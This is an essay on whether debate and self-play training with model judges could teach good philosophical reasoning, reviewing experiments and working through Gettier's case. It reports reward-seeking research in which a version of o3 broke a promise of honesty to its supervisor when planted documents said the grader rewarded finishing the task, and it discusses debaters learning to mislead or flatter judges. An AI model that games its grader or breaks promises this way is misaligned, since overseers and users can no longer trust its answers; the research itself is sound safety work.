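A small gap between a model's reward on practised problems and on new ones doesn't show that its skills carry over, because the model can earn the same reward on both by using the same trick. Suppose a model trained on verifiable rewards earns 0.90 on practised problems and 0.77 on new ones, while a model trained with a judge earns 0.88 on both but solves only 70% of the new ones. The second model has no gap in reward, but it is worse at mathematics. In the actual experiment, training on verifiable rewards produced the larger gap but also the highest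 accuracy on new problems.

Kenton and colleagues found further support for this reading when they repeated the training with only a fifth of the practice problems. With verifiable rewards, the model learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones. The gap between its results on practice and new problems widened a lot, compared with only a little when it trained with the judge alone. They conclude that learning to convince a judge, including by exploiting it, generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem.

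Another possible explanation is that a model rewarded for matching an answer key can memorise the answers to problems it sees repeatedly. Memorising is less useful with a judge, because the judge has no stored answer and reads the whole solution. Both explanations could be partly right.

If persuasion does carry over more easily than mathematics, a few bad training questions could do a lot of harm. Kenton and colleagues warn that a few problems on which the judge is easy to exploit might affect the model's behaviour on many others. This would matter for philosophy even if most of the training questions were about something else.

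### Games that have rules instead of a judge

The closest evidence about new fields comes from self-play with no judge to convince. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, and the rules of the game decided the winner. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many academic subjects.

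The table shows average scores across the eight sets. For comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
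| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all in base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The Llama model, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason, gained 1.4. Some of the base models' gain may come from learning to work through a problem and state an answer in the required form. In the games themselves, a base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player that moved at random. After training, it averaged 59.5% across six games, but an instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without any practice.

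The smallest Qwen model also improved on graduate-level science, from 30.6% to 40.1%. The model can't have learned chemistry from tic-tac-toe, so it must have become better at using knowledge it already had. That improvement could still be valuable in philosophy, where a model may know the relevant arguments but use them poorly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues think that habits of reasoning carried over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. By its labels, the model late in training worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. In poker, for instance, a player with the lowest card compares losing one chip by folding with losing two by calling. The model calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The same habits appear in both places, but this doesn't show that training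 on the games led the model to use them in mathematics, since models trained in other ways also work through cases.

A model that always played against Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than a model that played against itself. This fits the argument for training the critic along with the proposer.

Unlike debaters, tic-tac-toe players can't win by misleading a judge, because the rules decide the winner. *SPIRAL* therefore gives some reason to think that competitive practice improves reasoning elsewhere when the right player wins, but it doesn't show what happens when a judge can be misled.

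### Debating with the answer key as judge

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, used an exchange that looks more like a debate.

1. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. A program picks two of them, usually with different final answers.
3. The model reads both solutions and writes a new one.
4. Each solution, from the first step or the third, earns +1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't.

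Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning produced higher accuracy than ordinary verifiable-reward training. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest model tested, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.3% when the model answered alone. When five copies read one another's solutions and then voted, it rose from 53.6% to 61.6%. The smaller models gained less, between one and two points when they answered alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra solutions the model practises on.

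All the training and test questions were in mathematics, so the study doesn't measure transfer to a new field. It also has no judge to persuade. It does include a mathematical model of when reading other people's answers should help. In simplified notation, the expected belief in the correct answer after round $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{A_{t-1} + C}$$

- $p_{t-1}$ is the model's belief in the correct answer before the round, between 0 and 1.
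- $A_{t-1}$ is the weight of evidence behind that belief.
- $C$ is the weight that the round adds, from the other answers and from the model's own critique of them.
- $\delta_{t-1}$ is the advantage of the critique. It is positive if the critique puts more weight on the correct answer than the model's existing belief would.

The equation assumes that the other copies are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself. Suppose the model starts with a belief of 0.6 with a weight of 20. Its critique has a weight of 10, of which 7 goes to the correct answer. If the critique only repeated the existing belief, 6 would go to the correct answer, so the advantage is 1. The other answers add a weight of 10, which makes $C$ equal to 20 and the total weight 40. The belief therefore rises by 1/40, from 0.6 to 0.625. With an advantage of zero, it would on average stay at 0.6, however many answers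 the model read.

The exchange helps only if the critique favours the truth. Training pushes the critique in that direction when the reward is based on an answer key, but a reward based on a judge's verdict pushes it towards whatever the judge accepts. The critique could then favour a false answer on questions the judge gets wrong.

### Does self-play teach anything new?

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a program checks the answers by running code. Earlier work had found that this practice also raised mathematics scores, so it is another case of a skill carrying over between fields, though again with an automatic check.

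Chae and colleagues gave the model many attempts at each problem to see what it had gained. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, this chance is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose the original model solves one problem half the time and a second problem 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate is 26% for the original model and 45% for the trained one. If a model gets a hundred attempts at each problem and needs only one success, the average rises to about 93% for the original model but only 50% for the trained one, because it never solves the second problem.

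The experiments showed a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play remains limited by what the original model could already do, but they tested only one system, at two small sizes. They also argue formally that training cannot produce solutions to which the original model gave zero probability. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so this limit is less strict in practice.

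A debater limited in this way could still become more useful. If a model writes an excellent philosophical argument once in fifty attempts, training that makes it do so every time would be a large improvement. But that argument would have to earn a higher reward than the other forty-nine. Running the code identified the better attempts in the programming tasks, whereas a philosophical debate would rely on the judge to identify them.

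### When the skill that spreads is pleasing the grader

A model trained on verdicts may learn to work out what its grader rewards and then provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that simply does what its developers want can behave identically throughout training, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Their behaviour differs only when the grader's rewards don't match what the developers want.

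The researchers created such conflicts by changing what the model believed.

1. They wrote a set of false documents according to which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different one.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

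They put the claims in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might treat an odd instruction as false or identify it as a test.

In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The team tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

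The trend was weaker elsewhere. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use, but the size of the increase varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any preference it had read about.

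The finding may not hold for every model. In the December 2026 post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji reports trying the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after verifiable-reward training, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how developers trained it.

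Neither study tested a model trained through debate, but there is still reason to worry about debate because its prompts openly direct the model's attention to the judge. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer in their prompt that the judge "must be convinced of your correctness", and explained how to write "in order to win the debate and be rewarded". Thinking about the judge is part of the task in a debate, but it would be a problem if the model kept doing so when answering a user's question. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek reward only on tasks that resemble its training, but a user's question about knowledge would closely resemble the first turn of a debate about knowledge.

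### Why varied training might make this worse

Training on many kinds of question may favour skills that carry over, but it may also favour any other habit that earns reward on all of them, such as pleasing the judge.

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait even if nobody rewards it directly. The Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution, describes how. If each kind of output becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the change in the share of outputs with a trait is

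$$\Delta T = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, T)}{\bar{R}}$$

Here, $T$ is 1 for an output that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, $R$ is the reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, and the covariance measures how much $T$ and $R$ vary together. Suppose 40% of a model's answers check special cases, and these answers earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.5. After one round, the share that check special cases rises to about 48%. If 40% of the answers flatter the judge instead, and the average rewards are the same, that share also rises to about 48%.

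*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which the reward depended on the quality of an action and never on a separate trait, but the researchers varied how common the trait was among good actions. Traits that went with good actions spread, and traits that went with poor ones declined. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with testable quantities.

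The post *Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to varied training, using a simplified mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with skills that earn reward without any thought about reward. It predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough diversity can make it dominant even in a language model that rarely thinks about reward at first.

Training on a greater variety of tasks gives general habits a relative advantage over specialised skills. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. Each specialised skill gets about 1,000 of them if the run covers ten kinds of task, but only about ten if it covers a thousand. A habit that helps on every task can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases.

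The same argument applies to good general habits, such as checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Training on varied questions could spread either careful reasoning or pleasing the judge, depending on which earns more reward across all the questions. In mathematics, a judge can check many steps, so it often rewards careful reasoning. If judges respond mainly to confidence and polish in philosophy, adding philosophy questions to the mixture could strengthen the habit of pleasing the judge. The models in these studies are simplified, and nobody has measured the effect in debate training.

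### Telling better reasoning from better persuasion

A higher win rate with a new judge could come from either. In this invented example, a debater writes its own answers, and a judge that wasn't used in its training approves or rejects them.

| | Answers that are correct | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
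| After learning to reason better | 65% | 70% | 30% | 56% |
| After learning to persuade better | 50% | 75% | 37% | 56% |

The final win rate is the same in both cases. They differ in the first column, which a researcher can fill in only for a field with an answer key. A direct test would train debaters on short stories, then give them mathematics problems with no judge or opponent and count the correct answers. A comparison model should receive the same amount of training on the same stories without debate, because *SPIRAL* suggests that almost any kind of practice can help a model that has had little training. If the debaters won more debates about mathematics but solved no more problems, their skill at persuasion would have carried over but not their reasoning.

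Such a test could also train debaters on mathematics and then test them on science or law, or any field where experts agree on enough answers to make a key. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then tested them on a related point, but this measured what the readers had learned, not the debaters' skill.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could provide a second kind of evidence without an answer key. Researchers could train one copy of a debater on documents saying that judges favour the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and another on documents saying that judges favour the view that knowledge has no analysis. They would then ask both copies what knowledge is, without mentioning a judge. If the answers followed the judges' supposed preferences more strongly after debate training than before, the training would have taught the model to please its judge. To rule out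 that the documents had simply made one view more familiar, the researchers would need matching documents that attributed the same preferences to someone with no power over the model's reward.

Unchanged answers would rule out one bad explanation for the model's success, but would not show that it reasoned well, since a model can stick to a wrong answer. A capable model might also realise it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised that the researchers had set the grader's preference against the user's, and sided with the user because it took the conflict to be a test.

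## Could a model judge reward good philosophy?

Imagine a proposer–critic debate on whether knowledge is justified true belief. The proposer says it is, and the critic objects with a case from Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. The critic argues that Smith's belief was justified and true but was not knowledge, so the definition is wrong.

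The judge can check some steps in this debate as easily as a line of algebra, but the outcome depends on others that are much harder to check.

### What can a judge check about ten coins?

| Move in the debate | What the judge would have to check | How far a check can go |
|---|---|---|
| The critic quotes an assumption from Gettier's paper | Whether the paper contains the sentence | A program can search the text |
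| Smith's conclusion follows from his beliefs about Jones | Whether the inference is valid | A program can test it once someone has translated it into logic |
| Smith's belief meets the proposer's definition | Whether it is true, he holds it and he is justified | The judge can settle this if both sides agree about justification |
| Smith does not know | Whether the word "know" applies to him | The judge can consult only its own view or other people's |
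| This case is reason enough to drop the definition | How much one counterexample should weigh | Philosophers have no agreed scale |

Whether Smith's belief meets the definition depends partly on assumptions. In the story, he holds the belief and it is true, but his justification depends on two principles that Gettier stated openly. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith was about Jones getting the job. The other is that a person who is justified in believing one claim and deduces another from it is also justified in believing the second. A proposer who rejects either principle can deny that the case fits the definition. The judge can check that the case fits if both principles hold, and whether the proposer relies on a principle in one speech and rejects it in the next.

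Logic alone cannot decide the next step. The critic's argument runs as follows:

1. Smith has a justified true belief about the coins.
2. If knowledge is justified true belief, then Smith knows.
3. Smith does not know.
4. Therefore, knowledge is not justified true belief.

The proposer can keep the first two premises, insist on the definition and conclude that Smith does know. Both arguments are valid, so a judge that checked only validity would have to call a draw. The debaters disagree about the third premise, and logic alone can't support or refute it.

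Even a judge that agrees with the critic about Smith must decide how much the example matters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses the same example in an essay on AI systems and philosophy. He explains that philosophers propose an analysis of a concept and test it against their intuitions about cases. They usually give those intuitions a lot of weight but not unlimited weight, so they sometimes keep a simple and appealing definition despite an awkward case. They aim for reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles and judgments about cases fit together as well as possible, though two philosophers can reach different equilibria.

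Bayes' rule gives a simple way to think about the weight of a case. Let $D$ mean that the definition is right, and $I$ that the judge has the intuition that Smith does not know. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid I)}{P(\text{not } D \mid I)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(I \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident in the definition. If it thinks it would have this intuition 10% of the time when the definition is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, its confidence falls to 10%. If it distrusts intuitions about odd cases and puts the two figures at 40% and 60%, its confidence falls only to 40%. A second case, such as Dharmottara's travellers and the mirage, would then lower it to 31% if errors in the two intuitions were independent, but would add little if the same mistake could cause both.

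Researchers could estimate these figures by counting how often such intuitions were right in past philosophical disputes, but only if they had an answer key to those disputes. Without one, each debater can argue for the figures that suit its side, and the judge has nothing to compare them with.

### Which of the measured gains would carry over?

Debate helped judges in earlier experiments by revealing evidence they lacked, showing them both sides and pointing out errors. Each has some counterpart in the debate about knowledge.

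Verified quotations would help least. They could stop a debater from misrepresenting Gettier, but they could not show that Gettier was right. In the QuALITY experiments, the text of the story could settle what happened in it, but no text can settle what knowledge is in that way. Debaters would also have less to reveal to the judge, since a capable model has probably been trained on texts that discuss Gettier's case and many of the replies to it. A debater could still remind the judge of an argument that the judge had not connected with the question.

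In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, most of debate's advantage over a lone consultant came from the judge hearing both sides, which could help here too. A judge that hears only the critic may not consider that a defender could reject one of Gettier's principles. But when equally skilled debaters cancel each other out, the judge is left with its own leaning, and a model judge probably leans against the definition because so many textbooks present Gettier's case as its refutation. If the judge sides with the critic whichever side argues better, training will teach the proposer to answer that knowledge is not justified true belief. That may well be the correct answer, but the model would have learned it from the judge's existing opinion.

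Pointing out errors has the closest counterpart in philosophy. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a useful critic often found an input that made a program fail. Gettier's case is a similar input for a definition of knowledge. The definition implies that Smith knows, and the critic says he doesn't. This gives the judge a specific case to assess, which is more useful than a complaint that the definition is too simple.

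The expected output of a program comes from the task's instructions, while the expected output for a definition of knowledge comes from an intuition, which may be mistaken. Programming tests can be mistaken too, as in the BigCodeBench task with the missing date, but there a careful reader could find the error by checking the instructions. The word "know" has no written instructions that could be used in the same way.

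### What would make one critic better than another?

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Both conditions are harder to apply without an answer key.

A developer could rate critics by how many checkable mistakes they find, such as misquotations, invalid steps and cases that do not fit the definition. This would be fairly easy to measure, and useful because bad philosophy contains many such mistakes. But a critic could excel at finding them and still be no better than the judge at deciding whether Smith has knowledge in a Gettier case.

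Another option is to rate the critic and the judge by how closely their verdicts match those of epistemologists. But in the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, no view of knowledge attracted even a third of philosophers, so there would be no clear verdict to match. Where experts do agree, this measure would reward a critic for predicting their opinion even if it were wrong.

"Better" might also mean quicker to reach the view the judge would hold after long reflection. This standard does not need an outside authority, and a developer could approximate that view by giving the judge much more time to think. The approximation would fail if the judge used the extra time to find reasons for its initial opinion.

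The second condition, that the judge checks, also means something different in philosophy. A judge can't calculate whether Smith knows, but it can vary the case and compare it with others. It can check whether the verdict would change if Smith had counted the coins in his own pocket, or whether the travellers who found water under the rock also lacked knowledge if Smith did. A judge that treats two similar cases differently should be able to name a relevant difference. These checks can expose an unstable judgment, but a judge can also give consistent answers that are wrong every time.

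Another problem arises if the judge reliably penalises misquotation but is unsure about everything else. A critic can then gain more by catching a slip in the proposer's account of Gettier than by challenging the definition. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics already focused some of their effort on the wording of the problems. In philosophy, debates could drift towards small, provable faults, and the proposer could learn to write answers that avoid such faults but say very little.

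### Where debate is most needed

Kenton and colleagues see tasks without ground truth as the main reason to develop debate. Their post on the experiment adds that almost every task has some part that a program cannot score. For example, a coding agent should write code that other people can maintain, as well as code that passes its tests. Writing quality, open-ended research and questions of taste are even harder to score. Developers already need model judges for such tasks, so the realistic alternative to debate may be a judge that receives no objections.

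They expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, while models judge the individual answers. For philosophy, those rules would have to include some view of what makes an argument good, since the judge needs instructions. Telling it to reward "the answer best supported by intuitions about cases" would favour the critic who raises Gettier cases, while telling it to prefer simple definitions would favour the debater who proposed the definition.

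Kenton and colleagues also give the main reason for doubt. Their mathematics experiments had an "objective truth anchor", and they warn that without one, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive, flattering or plausible. This does not contradict their hope, but the lack of an anchor, which is why debate is needed, also makes it harder for the judge to give useful rewards.

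In Arcadia Alignment's experiments on formal proofs, rebuttals seem to have misled a judge that could not run the proof checker. Because the proofs had definite answers, the researchers could see that the proposer's accuracy fell as its win rate rose. The same may happen in philosophical debates, but researchers would see only the rising win rate because they would have no answer key for measuring accuracy.

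One response is to train judges and debaters on questions with known answers, in the hope that they learn general standards of argument. Some standards seem to apply to every subject. A debater should quote its opponent fairly, use a word in the same sense throughout, answer the objection actually made and admit when a conclusion depends on an unproved premise. A judge that learned to reward these habits on mathematics and short stories might also reward them in a philosophical debate about knowledge.

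But other standards are specific to a field. In mathematics, a single counterexample refutes a general claim. A judge that applied this rule to philosophy would treat Gettier's case as decisive once it accepted the intuition that Smith does not know. On Carlsmith's account, philosophers can also revise that intuition, so the judge would unknowingly settle a question they disagree about.

### Whose philosophy?

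Carlsmith is interested in this kind of reasoning because advanced AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations people have never considered. We have some practice deciding what counts as honest or harmful in familiar cases, and philosophy is one way we extend such concepts to new cases. For a machine-learning system, extending them is a problem of generalising beyond its training data.

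Carlsmith calls the goal "human-like philosophy", because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics. People may still care a great deal about how these concepts are extended, and their preferences may depend on accidents of human psychology. Teaching a model philosophy might then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. Different people would also reflect in different ways, so developers would have to decide whose way the model should learn.

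What counts as a good judge depends on whether there is a fact about what knowledge is. If there is, a good judge tends to find it; otherwise, a good judge weighs cases and principles in a way that the relevant people would endorse on reflection. Human verdicts would be better evidence of what those people would endorse than of an independent fact, but only if people gave them carefully and without being manipulated.

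Some cases may have no answer under either view. Carlsmith's example is whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, where there may be nothing to find out and less reason to care. A debate still produces a winner, so training would push the model towards a definite answer even when there isn't one. The judge could avoid this only if the rules let it reward an answer such as "the concept does not settle this case", and debaters might then overuse that answer because it is hard to attack.

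Carlsmith thinks that a sufficiently advanced system will be capable of human-like philosophy, since it will understand how people reason. The harder problem is making it disposed to reason that way when it could do otherwise, and debate training acts on this disposition. A model might be able to answer the question about Smith as a careful philosopher would and still give the answer its judge rewards, because the reward has never depended on careful reasoning.

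Feedback is scarcer in philosophy than in other fields where answers are hard to check. Nobody can yet test a forecast about 2040, but researchers can grade the same forecaster's predictions about next month. They can also test safety arguments for a new system on systems where a mistake would do less harm. Carlsmith notes that philosophy, and ethics above all, offers no such substitute for direct testing. We can observe which positions become popular, but popularity doesn't show that a position is right.

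The essay does not conclude that developers must solve philosophy before they build advanced AI. People often make mistakes about philosophical questions, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, and they can correct most of them later. Carlsmith considers manipulation more urgent, because people will rely on AI systems that can manipulate them, including for help with this research. Debate training raises the same problem immediately, because to penalise a debater for manipulating the judge, developers would need to say where legitimate persuasion ends. A model judge would then have to apply their answer to tactics nobody had foreseen.

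### Scoring arguments by their structure

If nobody can check the conclusion, a developer might score the argument instead. This requires a theory of what makes an argument good, and there are several to choose from. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, review four:

- On the "geometrical" view, common in mathematics and formal logic, a good argument starts from solid premises and takes only valid steps.
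- Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca judged an argument by whether it persuades its audience, which could be an imagined audience of ideally rational people.
- Toulmin thought that standards vary by field, so that an experiment can support a claim in biology but not a theorem.
- Van Eemeren and Grootendorst counted an argument as good if no opponent following the rules of discussion has a strategy that defeats it.

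Supporters of debate training hope it will produce answers that no opponent could refute, but the reward depends on whether a particular judge was persuaded in a particular debate. These two standards agree only if the critic finds the best available objection and the judge recognises it. Bricman and colleagues also point out that a failed search for objections proves a claim only when the search is exhaustive. Some methods in formal logic allow an exhaustive search, but nobody can list every possible objection to a definition of knowledge.

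Their own method, ArgRank, is meant to replace the judge's overall impression with a calculation. It treats the statements in a debate as points in a network and adapts PageRank, Google's early search algorithm, which ranks a web page higher when other important pages link to it. Similarly, a statement scores higher when other well-supported statements support it. ArgRank then gives each side a single number, however long the debate is.

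The approach draws on coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection is that false beliefs can fit together too. The proposer in the knowledge debate could say that Smith knows, that people deny this only because they confuse knowledge with certainty, and that the definition explains both facts. These statements support one another, but so do the critic's. ArgRank might measure which side is better organised, but we can't tell from that whether Smith knows.

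Bricman and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model, DebateGPT, to do well on this measure. They trained it through self-play, mostly on synthetic text, and aimed to use each statement's ArgRank score as the reward. They thought the method might eventually produce superhuman reasoning, given several further advances. Bricman acknowledged that the early results were poor and that the initial goal had been only to get the ideas running, and planned to replace ArgRank with established methods for analysing arguments. DebateGPT is a direct attempt to train philosophical debaters without an answer key. It gives no evidence that such training works, though one rough first attempt doesn't show that it can't.

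The philosopher Gregor Betz set a narrower goal for Argunauts, a project that trains open models to analyse arguments. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes rewards based on features that a program can check without knowing whether any conclusion is true. The model marks the claims in a passage, maps which claims support or attack others, and rewrites the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. In the hardest tasks, it also translates each line into formal logic.

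The program checks, for instance, that the model has left the original passage unchanged, that its logical formulas are well formed, that the conclusion follows and that every premise is needed. When a task combines several forms of analysis, the program also checks that they agree. If the marked passage shows one claim supporting another, the numbered argument must show the same relationship. A combination is harder to fake than any single format, because a change to one part has to match all the others.

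These checks do not test whether an added premise is true. In one example, a passage says that Super PACs, political committees that raise large sums for American elections, are reshaping the electoral system and giving their donors more power over the choice of candidates. The model concludes that the power of organised moneyed interests is growing. To make the argument valid, the published solution adds a premise that is not in the passage, roughly that if such organisations are reshaping the system and empowering their donors, then the power of moneyed interests is growing. The program then confirms that the conclusion follows.

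Almost any argument can pass a validity check if someone adds a premise of this kind. The critic's argument about Smith would pass, and so would the proposer's reversal of it. The check is still worthwhile because it makes both debaters state the premise they disagree on. A judge would then have to consider one sentence, "Smith does not know", instead of two long speeches. The dispute narrows much as it did in the prime-counting game of 2018, except that here the judge cannot test the last claim.

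Betz recognises that programs which check mainly formal features invite reward hacking. As a partial remedy, the program also explains what is wrong with a failed solution, which gives the model more to learn from than a pass or a fail. Some tasks were too hard for the starting models to solve even once, so the training adjusts its mix of exercises as the model improves. *Argunauts Training Phase III* describes work in progress, and its rewards concern the analysis of existing arguments. These rewards could be used to train a debater or judge to handle the checkable part of a philosophical debate, but the rest would need another source of reward.

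### How closely do model judges match people?

A developer could accept people's opinions as the only available standard and ask how well a model judge reproduces them. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 631 speeches about contested topics, such as whether to make more use of genetic engineering. Human experts wrote 152 of them, and older computer systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech in support of its topic.

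Some of the 23 models tested agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models usually did better, though the reasoning model o3 did comparatively badly. The strong judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written text. Qwen-72B gave speeches from GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average.

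Sternlicht and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to write new speeches, and all five model judges preferred these to the speeches by human experts. Two of the judges came from companies other than OpenAI, so a preference for writing from their own model family cannot fully explain the result. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 wrote better speeches or the judges share a preference for its style. In its written explanations, one judge often praised the speeches as clear and coherent.

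This is encouraging evidence that models can recognise a well-made speech, but it is little evidence that they can recognise a correct conclusion, because the raters had to score each speech on how well it supported its side. Good speeches for and against justified true belief could both earn a 5. A debater trained on such ratings would learn to argue well for any position, a skill more useful in debating competitions than in giving advice.

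*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a harder test that requires models to judge substance. It measures whether they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Like a philosophical argument, a proposal can be clear and well organised and still rest on a bad idea.

The benchmark shows how much work it takes to get a usable standard from expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to predict attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers took part, and four scored the proposals for each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

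At first, one researcher's preference matched those of others 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but slightly lower than before across all confidence levels, at 49%, so discussion alone did not produce the improvement. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

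The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, but only when it used the most reasoning. With little reasoning, it matched 48%. Because the benchmark is small, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance.

Two of the models' mistakes would also matter in a debate. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. A debate about knowledge would be like those 18 pairs, since both sides answer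 the same question.

Giving the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. That could raise agreement with the labels without improving the models' judgment of research, and a debater that studied its judge this way would likewise be learning the judge's tastes.

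The results may underestimate what both people and models can do. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Few philosophers would want to defend a verdict they reached on an unfamiliar argument in ten minutes, and the published schedule supports that figure, with 150 minutes for 15 proposals.

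General ability does not seem to make a model good at this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work, but both scored near chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with the researchers, citing Fable 5's better results on pairs that answered different questions.

A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time could still provide a weak reward. If its errors were independent across votes, it would need about ten times as many votes as a judge at 77% to identify the experts' preferred proposal as reliably. But if it is always wrong about the same 40% of pairs, more votes will not help, and a debater trained on those votes will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

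*TasteVal* (2026) uses experimental outcomes to score how well models choose and interpret experiments, and its results look different. The best model outperformed human experts, even though the experts spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the field before each task, at least two attempted every task, and only the best attempt counted. *TASTE* and *TasteVal* test different skills, so the scoring alone may not explain the contrast. But it does show that poor agreement with expert preferences need not mean poor research ability. Researchers can tell the two apart only because experiments have results. If a model judge disagreed with most epistemologists about Smith, no experiment could show who was mistaken.

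## How could one test whether debate training helps where no key exists?

A test of debate training on open philosophical questions needs a substitute for the answer key. Elasky and colleagues eventually want to study research proposals and other work that is hard to check, but they began with programming and logic, where they could check whether the judge's labels were right. The main substitutes are a hidden key from another field, a stronger judge, expert ratings, and checks that do not depend on the verdict.

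### Hiding the key to a whole field

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan proposed testing debate training in a new field that has an answer key, without using that key in training.

1. Train a debater and a judge together on several kinds of task with reliable answers, so that the judge learns what a sound argument looks like.
2. Freeze the judge's weights.
3. Choose a new kind of task that also has a key, and train a separate debater on it through self-play, rewarded only by the frozen judge.
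4. Use the new key to measure how often the judge is right.

The training tasks could be short stories, mathematics and programming, with law as the new field. The researchers could also count how often the trained model answers correctly by itself. A good result would show that a judge can reward correct answers in a field without being trained on correct answers from it, as a judge of philosophy would have to.

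The judge may already know a lot of law, though. Testing a blind judge, which reads no arguments, would show how much. If it scored 85% and the judge that read the debates scored 87%, the debates would have added only two percentage points.

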